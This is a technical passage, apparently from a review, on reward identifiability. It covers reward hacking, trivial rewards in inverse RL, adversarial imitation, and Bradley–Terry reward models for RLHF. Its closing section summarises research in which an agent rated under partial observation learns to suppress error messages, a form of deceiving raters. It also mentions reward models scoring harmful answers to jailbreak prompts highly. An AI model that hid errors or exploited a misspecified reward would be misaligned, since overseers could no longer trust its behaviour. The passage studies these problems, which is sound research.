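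A trivial reward is unhackable with respect to every reward because it ranks all options equally. Unhackability is therefore not transitive, unlike equivalence. For example, the zero reward is unhackable with respect to both r and −r, but r and −r are hackable with respect to each other unless r is trivial.

Their Theorem 1 shows that the weaker demand gains almost nothing. It assumes finitely many states and actions, that the agent can reach every state, and policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. If a set of such policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are also equivalent on it. An open set here is one that contains, along with each of its policies, all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. The set of all stochastic policies contains one, so over that set two rewards are unhackable only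 if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial. (The paper's abstract says that one of them must be constant, which leaves out equivalent pairs and trivial rewards that vary.)

If two non-trivial rewards are not equivalent, their arrows on the polytope point in different directions, so moving in some direction increases one reward and decreases the other. A policy that uses every action lies in the interior of the polytope, where it can move slightly in any direction, including that one.

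Suppose there are three actions, with true rewards (3, 1, 0) and proxy rewards (2, 1, 0). One policy always takes action 2, and another takes action 1 with probability 0.49 and action 3 otherwise. The first policy averages 1 per step under both rewards, while the second averages 0.98 under the proxy and 1.47 under the true reward.

The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, meaning all those within some positive ε of the optimum. It also applies to the set of policies that take one action in each state with probability at least δ, where δ is below 1.

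If the set of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them have different occupancy measures, then for any reward there is a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or does not. If the robot can also randomise, it might clean the attic with probability 90% and never clean the other rooms. The proxy gives this policy a higher value than always cleaning only the kitchen, but the true reward gives it a lower one.

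They also worked through the two-state environment with γ = 0.5. Rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict orders of the four deterministic policies, and any reward that gives three of these policies equal value gives all four equal value. Each of the 12 orders corresponds to an arc on the circle of classes. Two rewards from the same arc order the deterministic policies the same way, but unless the rewards are equivalent, they order some randomised policies differently.

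Skalse and colleagues infer that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", and they recommend testing a policy trained on one before deploying it. They also call their definition arguably too strict, because two rewards count as hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite order, even if the difference between the policies is negligible or training would never find them. STARC distances are more informative, because optimizing a proxy at a small distance from the true reward can cause only a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. They also distinguish a good proxy from a trivial one, which is unhackable only because it gives no guidance. An agent trained on a trivial proxy could move from the best policy to the worst without changing its proxy score.

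## How learning algorithms arrive at a trivial reward

A solution set usually contains infinitely many rewards, but most algorithms return only one. Which one depends on the objective and sometimes on how the solver breaks ties. Kim and colleagues warn that a solver may return a constant reward. This can happen even for a deterministic agent, although trivial rewards make up a vanishingly small part of its solution set.

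### Ng and Russell's linear program

Ng and Russell wanted a reward that clearly separates the observed policy from its alternatives and is otherwise simple. Their linear program, which Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) restate in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, maximises

Σₛ min over a ≠ a₁ of (P_a₁(s) − Pₐ(s))(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

where a₁ is the observed action and Pₐ(s) is the row of Pₐ for state s. (Here λ is the size of a penalty, not a temperature.) R must make the observed policy optimal, and no entry may exceed a fixed bound in absolute value. The first sum adds up the gaps between the observed action and the next best one in each state. The second penalises large rewards and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. As The Gradient explains, a higher λ gives a simpler reward.

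The simplest reward of all is zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that zero is an optimal answer once λ reaches a critical value. To see why, take one state with two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, and suppose the agent always takes action 1. If the reward may depend on the action, the program maximises

r₁ − r₂ − λ(|r₁| + |r₂|).

Raising r₁ from 0 to 1 widens the gap by 1 and adds λ to the penalty, and so does lowering r₂ from 0 to −1. Each change improves the objective if λ is below 1 and worsens it if λ is above 1.

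| Penalty | Optimal rewards | Shape of the set |
|---|---|---|
| λ < 1 | (1, −1) | a point |
| λ = 1 | all with r₁ from 0 to 1 and r₂ from −1 to 0 | a square |
| λ > 1 | (0, 0) | a point |

This is degeneracy in the mathematical sense, with λ as the parameter. The set of optimal rewards has dimension 2 at λ = 1 and dimension 0 at every other value. At λ = 1, the set is a square with zero at one corner, and every other reward in it favours action 1. The algorithm instead collapses above 1, where it returns zero for a range of penalties even though the set of optimal rewards has its usual dimension of 0.

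Linear programming has its own definition of "degenerate", for a corner of the feasible region where more constraints hold with equality than there are unknowns. To write the example as a linear program, one adds unknowns t₁ and t₂ for the absolute values and requires t₁ ≥ r₁, t₁ ≥ −r₁, and the same for t₂. The zero reward is a degenerate corner because these four constraints and r₁ ≥ r₂ all hold with equality there, which makes five constraints for four unknowns. Only four constraints hold with equality at (1, −1), so that corner is not degenerate. This depends on how one writes the program, since leaving out r₁ ≥ r₂ would give the same answers but zero would no longer be degenerate.

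The learned reward jumps from (1, −1) to (0, 0) because the penalty uses absolute values. Doubling a reward doubles both the gap and the penalty, so any reward with a positive score can be scaled up to score higher until one of its entries reaches the bound. Unless there is a tie, the program therefore returns either zero or a reward as large as the bound allows. If the penalty used squares instead, the program would return 1/(2λ) for action 1 and −1/(2λ) for action 2 when λ is above 1/2. These values would shrink toward zero as λ rises but never reach it, so the reward would always rank the two actions correctly.

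The critical value depends on the environment and the policy. In the environment with states A and B, suppose the reward depends only on the state and the agent always heads for A. The gap is then R(A) − R(B) in both states, and the critical value is 2. If the agent always stays where it is, only constant rewards fit. These all have a gap of zero, so any positive penalty gives the zero reward.

Zhu and colleagues recommend searching for a λ just below the critical value, which gives the sparsest nonzero reward. They revived the program because most later methods solve harder, nonconvex problems and may return different answers on different runs, which is a drawback for neuroscientists who study animals' rewards. On a 16 × 16 grid, the program took 1.65 seconds to find a reward whose optimal actions matched the true ones in 94% of states.

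The program can also return zero because its assumptions are wrong. In another test, an agent on a 48 × 48 grid chased a target that moved whenever the agent reached it. No single non-trivial reward is likely to make such behaviour optimal throughout. Zhu and colleagues split the 2,022 recorded actions at each of the target's 48 moves and, for each part, required the agent to be optimal only in the states it visited during that part. The largest learned reward was at the target's true location every time.

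### Requiring a margin

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require a gap of at least 1 between the observed action and every alternative in every state, instead of maximising the gap. Among the rewards that satisfy this, they choose one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. All trivial rewards have a gap of zero, so none qualifies. In the example with one state and two actions, every reward of the form (t, t − 1) with t between 0 and 1 is optimal, and these rewards differ only by a constant.

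If no reward makes the observed policy strictly better than the alternatives, as with the agent that always stays, this program has no solution. That is more informative than an answer of zero. (Komanduru and Honorio also describe a class of problems in which zero is the only reward that fits, but no such problem exists, because constants fit every policy.)

When the transition probabilities are estimates, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to n² log(nk)/β², where β is the largest gap that a reward whose absolute values add up to 1 can achieve in every state. As β approaches zero, the number of samples needed grows without limit.

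A strict margin is impractical when demonstrators make mistakes. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, presents a soft version, which allows the reward to fall short of the margin but penalises the shortfall. With contradictory demonstrations, the zero reward can again be optimal. Suppose one demonstrator takes action 1 and another takes action 2, and the program penalises both squared rewards and shortfalls from a margin of 1. Favouring either action reduces one shortfall by as much as it increases the other and adds to the penalty on squared rewards, so the zero reward is optimal.

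Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich's maximum margin planning, from 2006, asks for a wider margin over behaviour that differs more from the demonstration. Two years earlier, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had used margins to imitate an expert. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has just crashed. Their algorithm keeps a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one, and repeats two steps:

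1. Find feature weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest possible margin.
2. Compute an optimal policy for those weights and add it to the list.

The algorithm stops when the margin falls to some small ε. Weights of zero are allowed, but they give a margin of zero, so the algorithm does not select them while other weights give a larger one. This difference disappears as the learned policies come to match the expert. If some mixture of those policies has exactly the expert's average features, the largest possible margin is zero, and zero weights achieve it.

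The collapse is easier to see in a simpler version of the algorithm. It sets the weights to the difference between the expert's discounted feature totals and a running average of the learned policies' totals. As imitation improves, this difference and the reward both shrink towards zero. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that a mixture of the learned policies performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, but they say that the algorithm may not recover that reward.

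### Normalisation and priors

Another common remedy is to fix some weighted sum of the reward's entries at 1. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) adds a linear constraint of this kind to avoid trivial solutions. Any choice of weights rules out the zero reward, but the constraint rules out every trivial reward only if the weighted sum is zero for all of them. If the sum were 5 for some trivial reward, a fifth of that reward would also be trivial and would satisfy the constraint.

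When the agent can reach every state, a weighted sum passes this test exactly when it is a multiple of the difference in total reward between two policies. For example, one can require the demonstrator to earn exactly 1 more in total reward than a specific worse policy. Requiring all the reward's entries to add up to 1 fails the test, which is why Kim and colleagues' normalisation did not rule out the constant reward.

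Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proposed a Bayesian approach that combines a prior over rewards with evidence from the agent's actions to produce a distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this distribution covers every reward that is compatible with the demonstrations and has support in the prior, but that researchers had used the method only in fairly simple environments.

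In a Bayesian model with noisy choices, a trivial reward is possible but becomes less probable as evidence accumulates. Suppose an agent picks the first of two actions ten times in a row. Under a constant reward, the probability of this is 1 in 1,024. At a temperature of 1, it is 28% if the first action is worth 2 more than the second. The evidence therefore favors the second reward over the constant one by a factor of nearly 300. If two rewards differ only by potential shaping, no amount of evidence changes their relative probability, which depends only on the prior.

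An algorithm that reports only the most probable reward can return zero. For example, a prior density proportional to exp(−5(|r₁| + |r₂|)) has a sharp peak at zero. If the agent always takes action 1, the most probable reward remains (0, 0) for the first ten choices. After eleven, its difference r₁ − r₂ is log 1.2, or about 0.18. The full distribution favours action 1 from the first choice. With a bell-shaped prior, which has a rounded peak, the most probable reward would also move away from zero after one choice.

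### When the planning method is unknown too

The methods above assume that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. In 2018 Armstrong and Mindermann studied what happens when the observer has to learn this as well. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that assigns a policy to every possible reward. If a person always takes action 1 of two, all of these pairs fit:

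| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| takes the best action | (1, 0) |
| takes the worst action | (0, 1) |
| takes action 1 whatever the reward | (0, 0) |

Observing more of the same behaviour cannot distinguish these pairs. The planner in the last row fits equally well with any reward, so for every policy, noisy or not, the rewards compatible with some planner fill the whole nk-dimensional space. Because this set has the same size for every policy, it is never degenerate in the mathematical sense, even though the data give no information about the reward.

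Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simplicity is not enough to single out the true explanation from these artificial ones. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward in any pair that fits produces the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The pair with the zero reward needs only that program plus a short instruction to ignore the reward, so its length is within a fixed number of bits of the minimum. The same is true of a planner that takes the best immediate action, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, and of a planner that takes the worst immediate action, paired with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does.

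Skalse and Abate call such pairs degenerate solutions because they do not solve the problem satisfactorily. The true explanation of a person's behaviour may well be longer, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes, information the policy does not contain.

The theorem does not completely rule out a simplicity preference. The fixed number of bits depends on the programming language and may be large enough to matter in practice. The theorem also does not show that a trivial pair is the shortest for any particular person.

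A more practical reply is to use evidence about the planner from other tasks. If an experimenter pays people for action 2 and they switch to it, they are not following a planner that always takes action 1. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps in 2019 and met significant practical difficulties. This approach also assumes that people plan the same way when nobody knows their reward, and that the payment is what they want in the experiment. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that inferring preferences requires some assumptions that observation cannot supply.

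Skalse and Abate cite models from psychology in which people discount the future hyperbolically, meaning that they are especially impatient about short delays, or are sensitive to risk. The planners in these models respond to rewards, so the zero reward can no longer explain every behaviour. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Skalse and Abate doubt that any realistic model will be free of error.

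### Imitation by an adversary

Neural networks made it possible to imitate experts in much larger environments. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner receives a reward for pairs that look like the expert's, and the learner and discriminator train in turn.

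With equal amounts of data from both, the best possible discriminator outputs μ_E/(μ_E + μ), where μ_E and μ are the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures. Suppose there is one state, and the expert takes action 1 80% of the time. If the reward is log D − log(1 − D), it changes with the learner's policy as follows:

| Learner takes action 1 | D for action 1 | D for action 2 | Reward for action 1 minus reward for action 2 |
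|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.67 | −0.81 |

The reward depends on the learner as much as on the expert, and it corrects the learner's errors in either direction. In any environment, the discriminator D is one half everywhere once the learner matches the expert, so any reward computed from D alone is constant. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) therefore call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward. An agent trained from scratch on the final reward would learn nothing about the task. The constant reward does not mean that the expert has no preferences.

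Fu and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the discriminator a special form,

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)),

where π is the learner's policy, which the algorithm knows, and f is a function that it learns. Their method is called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). When the learner matches the expert, D is still one half everywhere, but now this requires exp(f) = π, so f = log π. In the example, f is log 0.8 = −0.22 for action 1 and log 0.2 = −1.61 for action 2. The training reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π, has vanished as before. The expert's preference remains in f.

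In an environment with several states, log π is the reward whose value function is zero. It fits the expert but may work badly if the environment changes. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g(s) and a shaping term γh(s') − h(s), where s' is the next state. Suppose an expert with γ = 0.9 chooses to be in A next 80% of the time, whether it is now in A or B. This preference for A gives 0.9(h(A) − h(B)) = log 4, so h(A) − h(B) = 1.54. Because the expert behaves the same way in both states, g(A) − g(B) is also 1.54. This determines g and h up to a constant.

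Fu and colleagues prove this for deterministic environments in which the true reward depends only on the state. Their proof also requires a condition on how states connect, which an environment that strictly alternates between day and night shifts would fail. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the same discriminator and restriction to state-only rewards. Where that restriction is wrong, as for the earlier agent that stays in A 80% of the time and chooses evenly in B, the method has no exact answer.

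### Constant rewards in episodes that end

Many tasks end when the agent succeeds or fails, and a constant reward then encourages it to delay the ending or to hurry, depending on the sign. If an agent receives c at every step and nothing after the end, an episode of T steps is worth

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a constant reward of c = 1 adds up to 9.6 over ten steps and 63.4 over a hundred. The trivial rewards are still those that potential shaping produces from a zero reward, but now the potential v must be zero at the end state. This condition rules out every non-zero constant reward if the agent can influence when the episode ends.

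This matters for GAIL because researchers often use −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive, as the reward. When the learner matches the expert, these rewards equal 0.69 and −0.69 at every step. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of what can go wrong. An expert walks from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. A learner might instead return from state 2 to state 1 once before going to the goal.

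Half of the expert's moves go from state 1 to state 2, and half go from state 2 to the goal. Half of the learner's moves go from state 1 to state 2, a quarter go from state 2 to the goal, and a quarter go back to state 1. The best discriminator therefore outputs 1/2 for the move to state 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the step back. The reward, −log(1 − D), is then 0.69, 1.10 and 0 for these moves. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the learner's detour. If these rewards stayed fixed, moving back and forth forever would give a return of 34.8.

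Even a learner that has copied the expert perfectly still has an incentive to take the detour. With a constant reward of 0.69 per step, the expert's two steps are worth 1.38, while the detour's four steps are worth 2.73.

The reward log D has the opposite effect. It is always negative, so a simulated robot whose episode ends when it falls can limit its total penalty by falling at once. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that GAIL with this reward failed to learn tasks that could end in more than one way. AIRL's training reward, log D − log(1 − D), is zero when the learner matches the expert, so it creates no such incentive at that point. Early in training, however, the discriminator easily tells the learner's behaviour from the expert's, so the rewards are mostly negative. Kostrikov and colleagues found that learners then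 often end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

The sign of the reward can also make a method look better than it is. If the task is to stay upright, any positive reward encourages the right behaviour, whatever the discriminator has learned. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that this built-in bias may produce good results without any expert demonstrations, so success on these tasks is weak evidence that the method has learned the expert's reward.

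They treat the end of an episode as a state in which the agent stays forever, and learn a reward for it from the same discriminator. If this reward also equals c, every episode is worth c/(1 − γ) regardless of its length, so the constant reward is trivial again. According to the 2020 paper, this does not handle tasks with several possible endings, because the learned reward for the end state is the same after a success as after a failure. This can hinder learning when only some endings complete the task.

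## Reward models fitted to human comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two results they prefer than to demonstrate a task or score a result. Developers of language models therefore show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to their choices. This is the first stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers call the fitted function, usually a neural network, a reward model.

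### Only differences count

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, under which answer i beats answer j with probability

exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))).

The log-odds of preferring i to j therefore equal rᵢ − rⱼ. An entropy-regularised agent with one state, two actions and a temperature of 1 chooses between its actions by the same rule. Training fits the rewards that make the recorded judgements most probable, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts without changing the probabilities.

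These constants are trivial rewards in the sense used so far. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the episode ends after one action. There is no next state, so v(s) − γE[v(s')] reduces to v(s), and a reward is trivial exactly when it depends only on the prompt. For n prompts, the trivial rewards form an n-dimensional space, as they do in a Markov decision process with n states.

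### The comparison graph

If each answer is a point and an edge joins any two answers that people have compared, the solution set has one free dimension for each connected group of points. Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time and nobody has compared C with anything. A's reward must then exceed B's by ln 3, or about 1.10, while C can have any reward. The solution set has two dimensions, one for adding the same constant to the rewards of A and B and one for changing C's reward.

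Now suppose people also compare B with C and split 50–50. B and C must then have equal rewards, so the fitting rewards are (1.10, 0, 0) plus any constant added to all three, and one free dimension remains. The model also predicts that A would beat C 75% of the time, although nobody has compared A with C.

In general, the learned reward has one free constant for each connected part of the graph. If two rewards fit the same frequencies, their difference has the same value at both ends of every edge, and therefore throughout each connected part. A data set with 10,000 prompts and two answers to each has 20,000 rewards to learn but only 10,000 gaps to learn them from, which leaves 10,000 free constants.

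A neural network still gives every answer a definite score. *ResponseRank* (2025) warns that if people have compared poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code, the data give no basis for comparing scores across the two. Its method also uses information about how strong each preference is, which determines the gaps between rewards, but a constant can still be added to all of them.

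*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues for asking people to compare answers to different prompts, because such pairs tend to differ more in quality, which makes people's judgments more accurate. Each such comparison also removes one free dimension if it joins two parts of the graph that were separate. Connecting n prompts takes at least n − 1 of these comparisons.

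Whether the per-prompt constants are a case of degeneracy depends on which data sets one considers. If any pair of answers may be compared, and the parameters are the shares of comparisons that go to each pair, then almost every choice of shares gives a connected graph and one free dimension. There are more free dimensions only when all the shares linking two parts of the graph are exactly zero, so the per-prompt constants are degenerate in the mathematical sense. But if people only ever compare answers to the same prompt, the shares linking different prompts are always zero, and one constant per prompt is the ordinary case.

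A graph can also be barely connected. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, use algebraic connectivity, which is positive exactly when the graph is connected. If people compare B and C only four times and split evenly, the standard error of the gap between them is about 1, nearly as large as the gap between A and B. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is 0.1.

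### When no reward fits exactly

If the graph contains a loop, the frequencies may be inconsistent. For example, if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 50% of the time, then A should beat C 75% of the time. If A actually beats C 60% of the time, no reward fits. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) states that a connected graph has a fitting reward if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop, and that this reward is unique up to an additive constant.

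Xing tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The data covered 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, which gives 43 independent loop conditions. The part of the log-odds that no reward can represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single score for each model was correct (p = 0.008). The misfit added only 0.0034 bits of loss per comparison, and it may arise simply because the votes mix many prompts and voters.

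In such cases training returns the reward that fits best. If the graph is connected and all the frequencies lie strictly between 0 and 1, that reward is also unique up to a constant. Contradictory judgements therefore make the fit worse without changing the number of free dimensions.

### Unanimous judgements

If A beats B in all ten comparisons, increasing the gap between their rewards always improves the fit, so no finite gap is best. A gap of 1.10 gives these judgements a probability of 5.6%, a gap of 5 gives them 93.5%, and a gap of 10 gives them 99.95%.

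In 1957, Ford found the exact condition for a finite best fit: for every way of dividing the answers into two groups, some answer in each group must have beaten one in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this using a graph with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. There must be a path along the arrows from every answer to every other. If A beats B in three of four comparisons and B always beats C, the condition fails because no arrow leaves C. The best-fitting gap between A and B is still 1.10, but the gap between B and C grows without limit. Butler and Whelan's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives a graph-based procedure for analysing data that fail the condition.

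With the recorded frequencies as parameters, this is a change of size at exceptional values. The set of best-fitting rewards has one dimension for connected data with frequencies strictly between 0 and 1, and it can become empty when some frequencies are exactly 0 or 1. The equation ax = b loses its solution in the same way when a is 0 and b is not. Trivial rewards play no part in this, since unanimous judgements are the strongest possible evidence against a constant reward. (Bong and Rinaldo use "degenerate" in yet another way, for winning probabilities that approach 0 or 1.)

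Small samples of comparisons are often unanimous. If the true probability that one response is preferred to another is 99%, ten comparisons will all go the same way about nine times in ten. With one judgement per pair, every pair is unanimous. This is the case in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic data set in which each item has a conversation, two possible final responses and a label for the preferred one. If the reward of each response could vary freely, the best fit would put an infinite gap between the two responses in each pair. In practice, a single network has to score all the responses, and developers can stop training early or penalise large rewards.

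*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared rewards. With this penalty, exactly one reward function is best, but some of its features come from the penalty instead of the data. When every comparison of two answers favours the same one, the learned gap between their rewards is 2.1 if the penalty's weight is 0.1, and 3.9 if it is 0.01. In the example where nobody has compared C, the penalty sets C's reward to zero and places A and B at equal distances on either side, so C ranks between them without any evidence.

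### Tied judgements and unknown noise

If every comparison splits 50–50 and the comparison graph is connected, only constant rewards fit. As with a noisy agent that acts uniformly at random, the solution set then contains only trivial rewards, but its dimension is unchanged, so it is not degenerate in the mathematical sense.

Tied data become the exception if the amount of noise is unknown. The log-odds are then β(rᵢ − rⱼ) for some unknown β > 0, the reciprocal of the temperature. As with an agent of unknown temperature, the data no longer determine the scale of the rewards. This adds one dimension to the set of reward functions that fit the data, unless all the judgements are tied.

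### Comparing stretches of behaviour

People can also compare what an agent does over several steps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* examines what such comparisons reveal about the reward function if the judge adds up discounted rewards and the observer has unlimited data. The paper allows rewards to depend on the next state. Some theorems are about whole trajectories, which begin in a possible starting state and never end, and others are about fragments of any finite length.

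| What people compare | Judgements | What remains unknown | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments | noisy, with known β | nothing | 3.8 |
| Whole trajectories | noisy, with known β | potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states | 3.9 |
| Fragments | without noise | at least the scale | 3.10 |
| Whole trajectories | without noise | at least the scale and the same shaping | 3.11 |
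| Lotteries over whole trajectories | without noise | exactly the scale and the same shaping | 3.12 |

(The table leaves out rewards for transitions that cannot happen or, for whole trajectories, that the agent can never reach.)

Theorem 3.8 covers the only case so far in which the data determine even the constant. Its proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, which serves as a reference because its total reward is 0 by definition. If β = 1 and people prefer the step 75% of the time, its reward must be 1.10. It is unclear what a person would be judging in such a comparison, but comparing nonempty fragments of unequal length also determines the constant. Under a constant reward of 1 with γ = 0.9, two steps are worth 1.9 and one step is worth 1, so people would prefer the longer fragment 71% of the time. Under a reward of zero, they would choose each fragment half the time. If all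 the fragments had the same length, the data would not determine the constant.

Comparisons of whole trajectories reveal less about the reward because shaping changes a trajectory's total only by the potential of its starting state. They can still reveal more than an agent's behaviour does. Under the trivial reward in the first section's example, every policy is worth 1 from A and 0 from B. The agent can't choose where it starts, so its behaviour doesn't reflect this difference, but a judge who compares trajectories from both states would favour those from A 73% of the time. The comparisons leave only a constant undetermined if the agent can start in either state, but they can't distinguish between any of the trivial rewards if it always starts in A.

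Judges who never make mistakes provide less information, because the frequency of mistakes shows how strong a preference is. Their comparisons reveal only the order of the fragments. Sometimes this order nearly determines the rewards. With one state, γ = 0.9, and two actions with rewards 1 and 1.9, taking the second action once is worth exactly as much as taking the first one twice, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. But in an environment where a single rewarded step leads to a state where nothing more happens, any positive reward for that step gives the same order. Theorem 3.10 shows that the ambiguity never goes beyond changes that preserve the order of the rewards and keep zero rewards at zero.

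Asking people to choose between lotteries, such as a coin toss between two trajectories, makes it possible to infer the relative strengths of their preferences. The scale of the reward function remains unknown, as it does for any ranking of policies.

### Hidden differences and inattentive judges

A 50–50 split may mean that two answers are equally good or that people failed to notice an important difference. Xing models this by writing the log-odds for a pair as

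η + β(rᵢ − rⱼ),

where β ≥ 0 measures how much attention people pay to the difference in value. The default η covers influences unrelated to the value the judge is meant to assess, such as the order of the answers or a familiar format.

If attention and the default can both vary from pair to pair, the judgements don't constrain the reward. Xing's Proposition 3 shows that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some defaults reproduce the data exactly. For example, if A beats B 75% of the time, A may be better by 1.10, with full attention (β = 1) and no default. A and B may also be equally good, with a default of 1.10 in A's favour, or A may be worse by 5, with β = 0.1 and a default of 1.60 in A's favour. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's unknown planners, the solution set is the whole space of rewards whatever the data, so it is never degenerate in the mathematical sense.

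Suppose instead that there are no defaults, but attention still varies between pairs. A reward then fits if it agrees with the majority on every pair that is not tied. In the example where A beats B and B ties with C, A's reward must exceed B's, but C's reward can be anything, because people may have paid no attention to the difference between B and C. Constant rewards no longer fit, but the solution set grows from one dimension to three, which leaves much more unknown than before.

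A standard reward model trained on human comparisons can learn the wrong ranking even if the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. A beats both B and C with about 60% of the votes, while B beats C with 88% because the difference between them is easy to see. If people compare each pair equally often, the fitted model ranks B above A.

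Recording response times as well as choices may help to recover the strength of a preference. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single judgement carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The task was perceptual, so it is less clear how well response times would distinguish close answers from difficult ones when people judge text.

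### Raters who want different things

A reward model usually combines judgements from many people without recording who made them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, but the few who need the grants care a great deal about them.

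Suppose 80% of users lose 1 from seeing the information and the other 20% gain g. Whatever the size of g, 80% of comparisons favor the alternative, so the fitted model scores the information 1.39 below it. The average effect is −0.8 + 0.2g, which is −0.6 if g = 1 and 19.2 if g = 100. More comparisons would not distinguish these cases. By Theorem 3.4, no method that sees only comparisons with hidden context can always rank answers by average reward, even with unlimited data.

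According to their Theorem 3.1, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, the average probability of beating the other answers. This also explains Xing's example, in which A beats the others 60% of the time on average and B 64%, so B ranks higher. The ranking matches the ranking by average reward if the hidden differences act like independent noise whose distribution has a regular shape and is the same for every answer. The differences do not act this way in the grant example, because people who want the information care much more than those who do not.

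If the unknown is the average reward, the solution set has full dimension for every set of frequencies that such raters could produce. Each rater's answers determine only how that rater ranks the options, so the size of any preference can change slightly without changing any judgement, and the average can move in every direction. This is again not degenerate in the mathematical sense.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that output a distribution of rewards for each answer. The theorem still applies to these models, but they can show where people disagree. Half of the HH-RLHF judgements concern helpfulness and half concern harmlessness, and the models are trained without labels for which is which. In one version, the learned average rewards accounted for 89% of the variation when trained on the helpfulness judgements, 77% on the harmlessness judgements and 53% on both together.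 A standard model trained on both gave the harmful answer a higher reward for 25.1% of prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. With the other version, scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted distribution reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) considers raters who see only part of what an agent does. A rater forms a belief about what happened from some observations, then compares the total rewards they expect given that belief. If raters see everything, their noisy comparisons determine the total reward of each trajectory up to one constant, which cannot affect the optimal policy. If they see only part, the comparisons can leave another kind of ambiguity in the reward.

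In one example, an agent installs software and can choose to suppress error messages. A successful installation produces the same log either way. If the rater thinks suppression and no suppression are equally likely given that log, their comparisons determine only the average of the rewards for the two cases. Raising the reward for success with suppressed errors by 10 and lowering the reward for ordinary success by 10 would not change their comparisons. An agent trained on a reward function that fits these comparisons may therefore learn to hide errors, even though the learning method correctly models the rater's limited view.

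Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 describes this ambiguity in general. The total rewards can change by any amounts that average to zero under the rater's belief for every observation, provided that rewards for individual states can add up to those amounts. These changes form a linear space and, unlike potential shaping, can alter which policies are optimal. In a second installation example, the space contains only zero, because no rewards for individual states add up to the one change that the rater could not detect.

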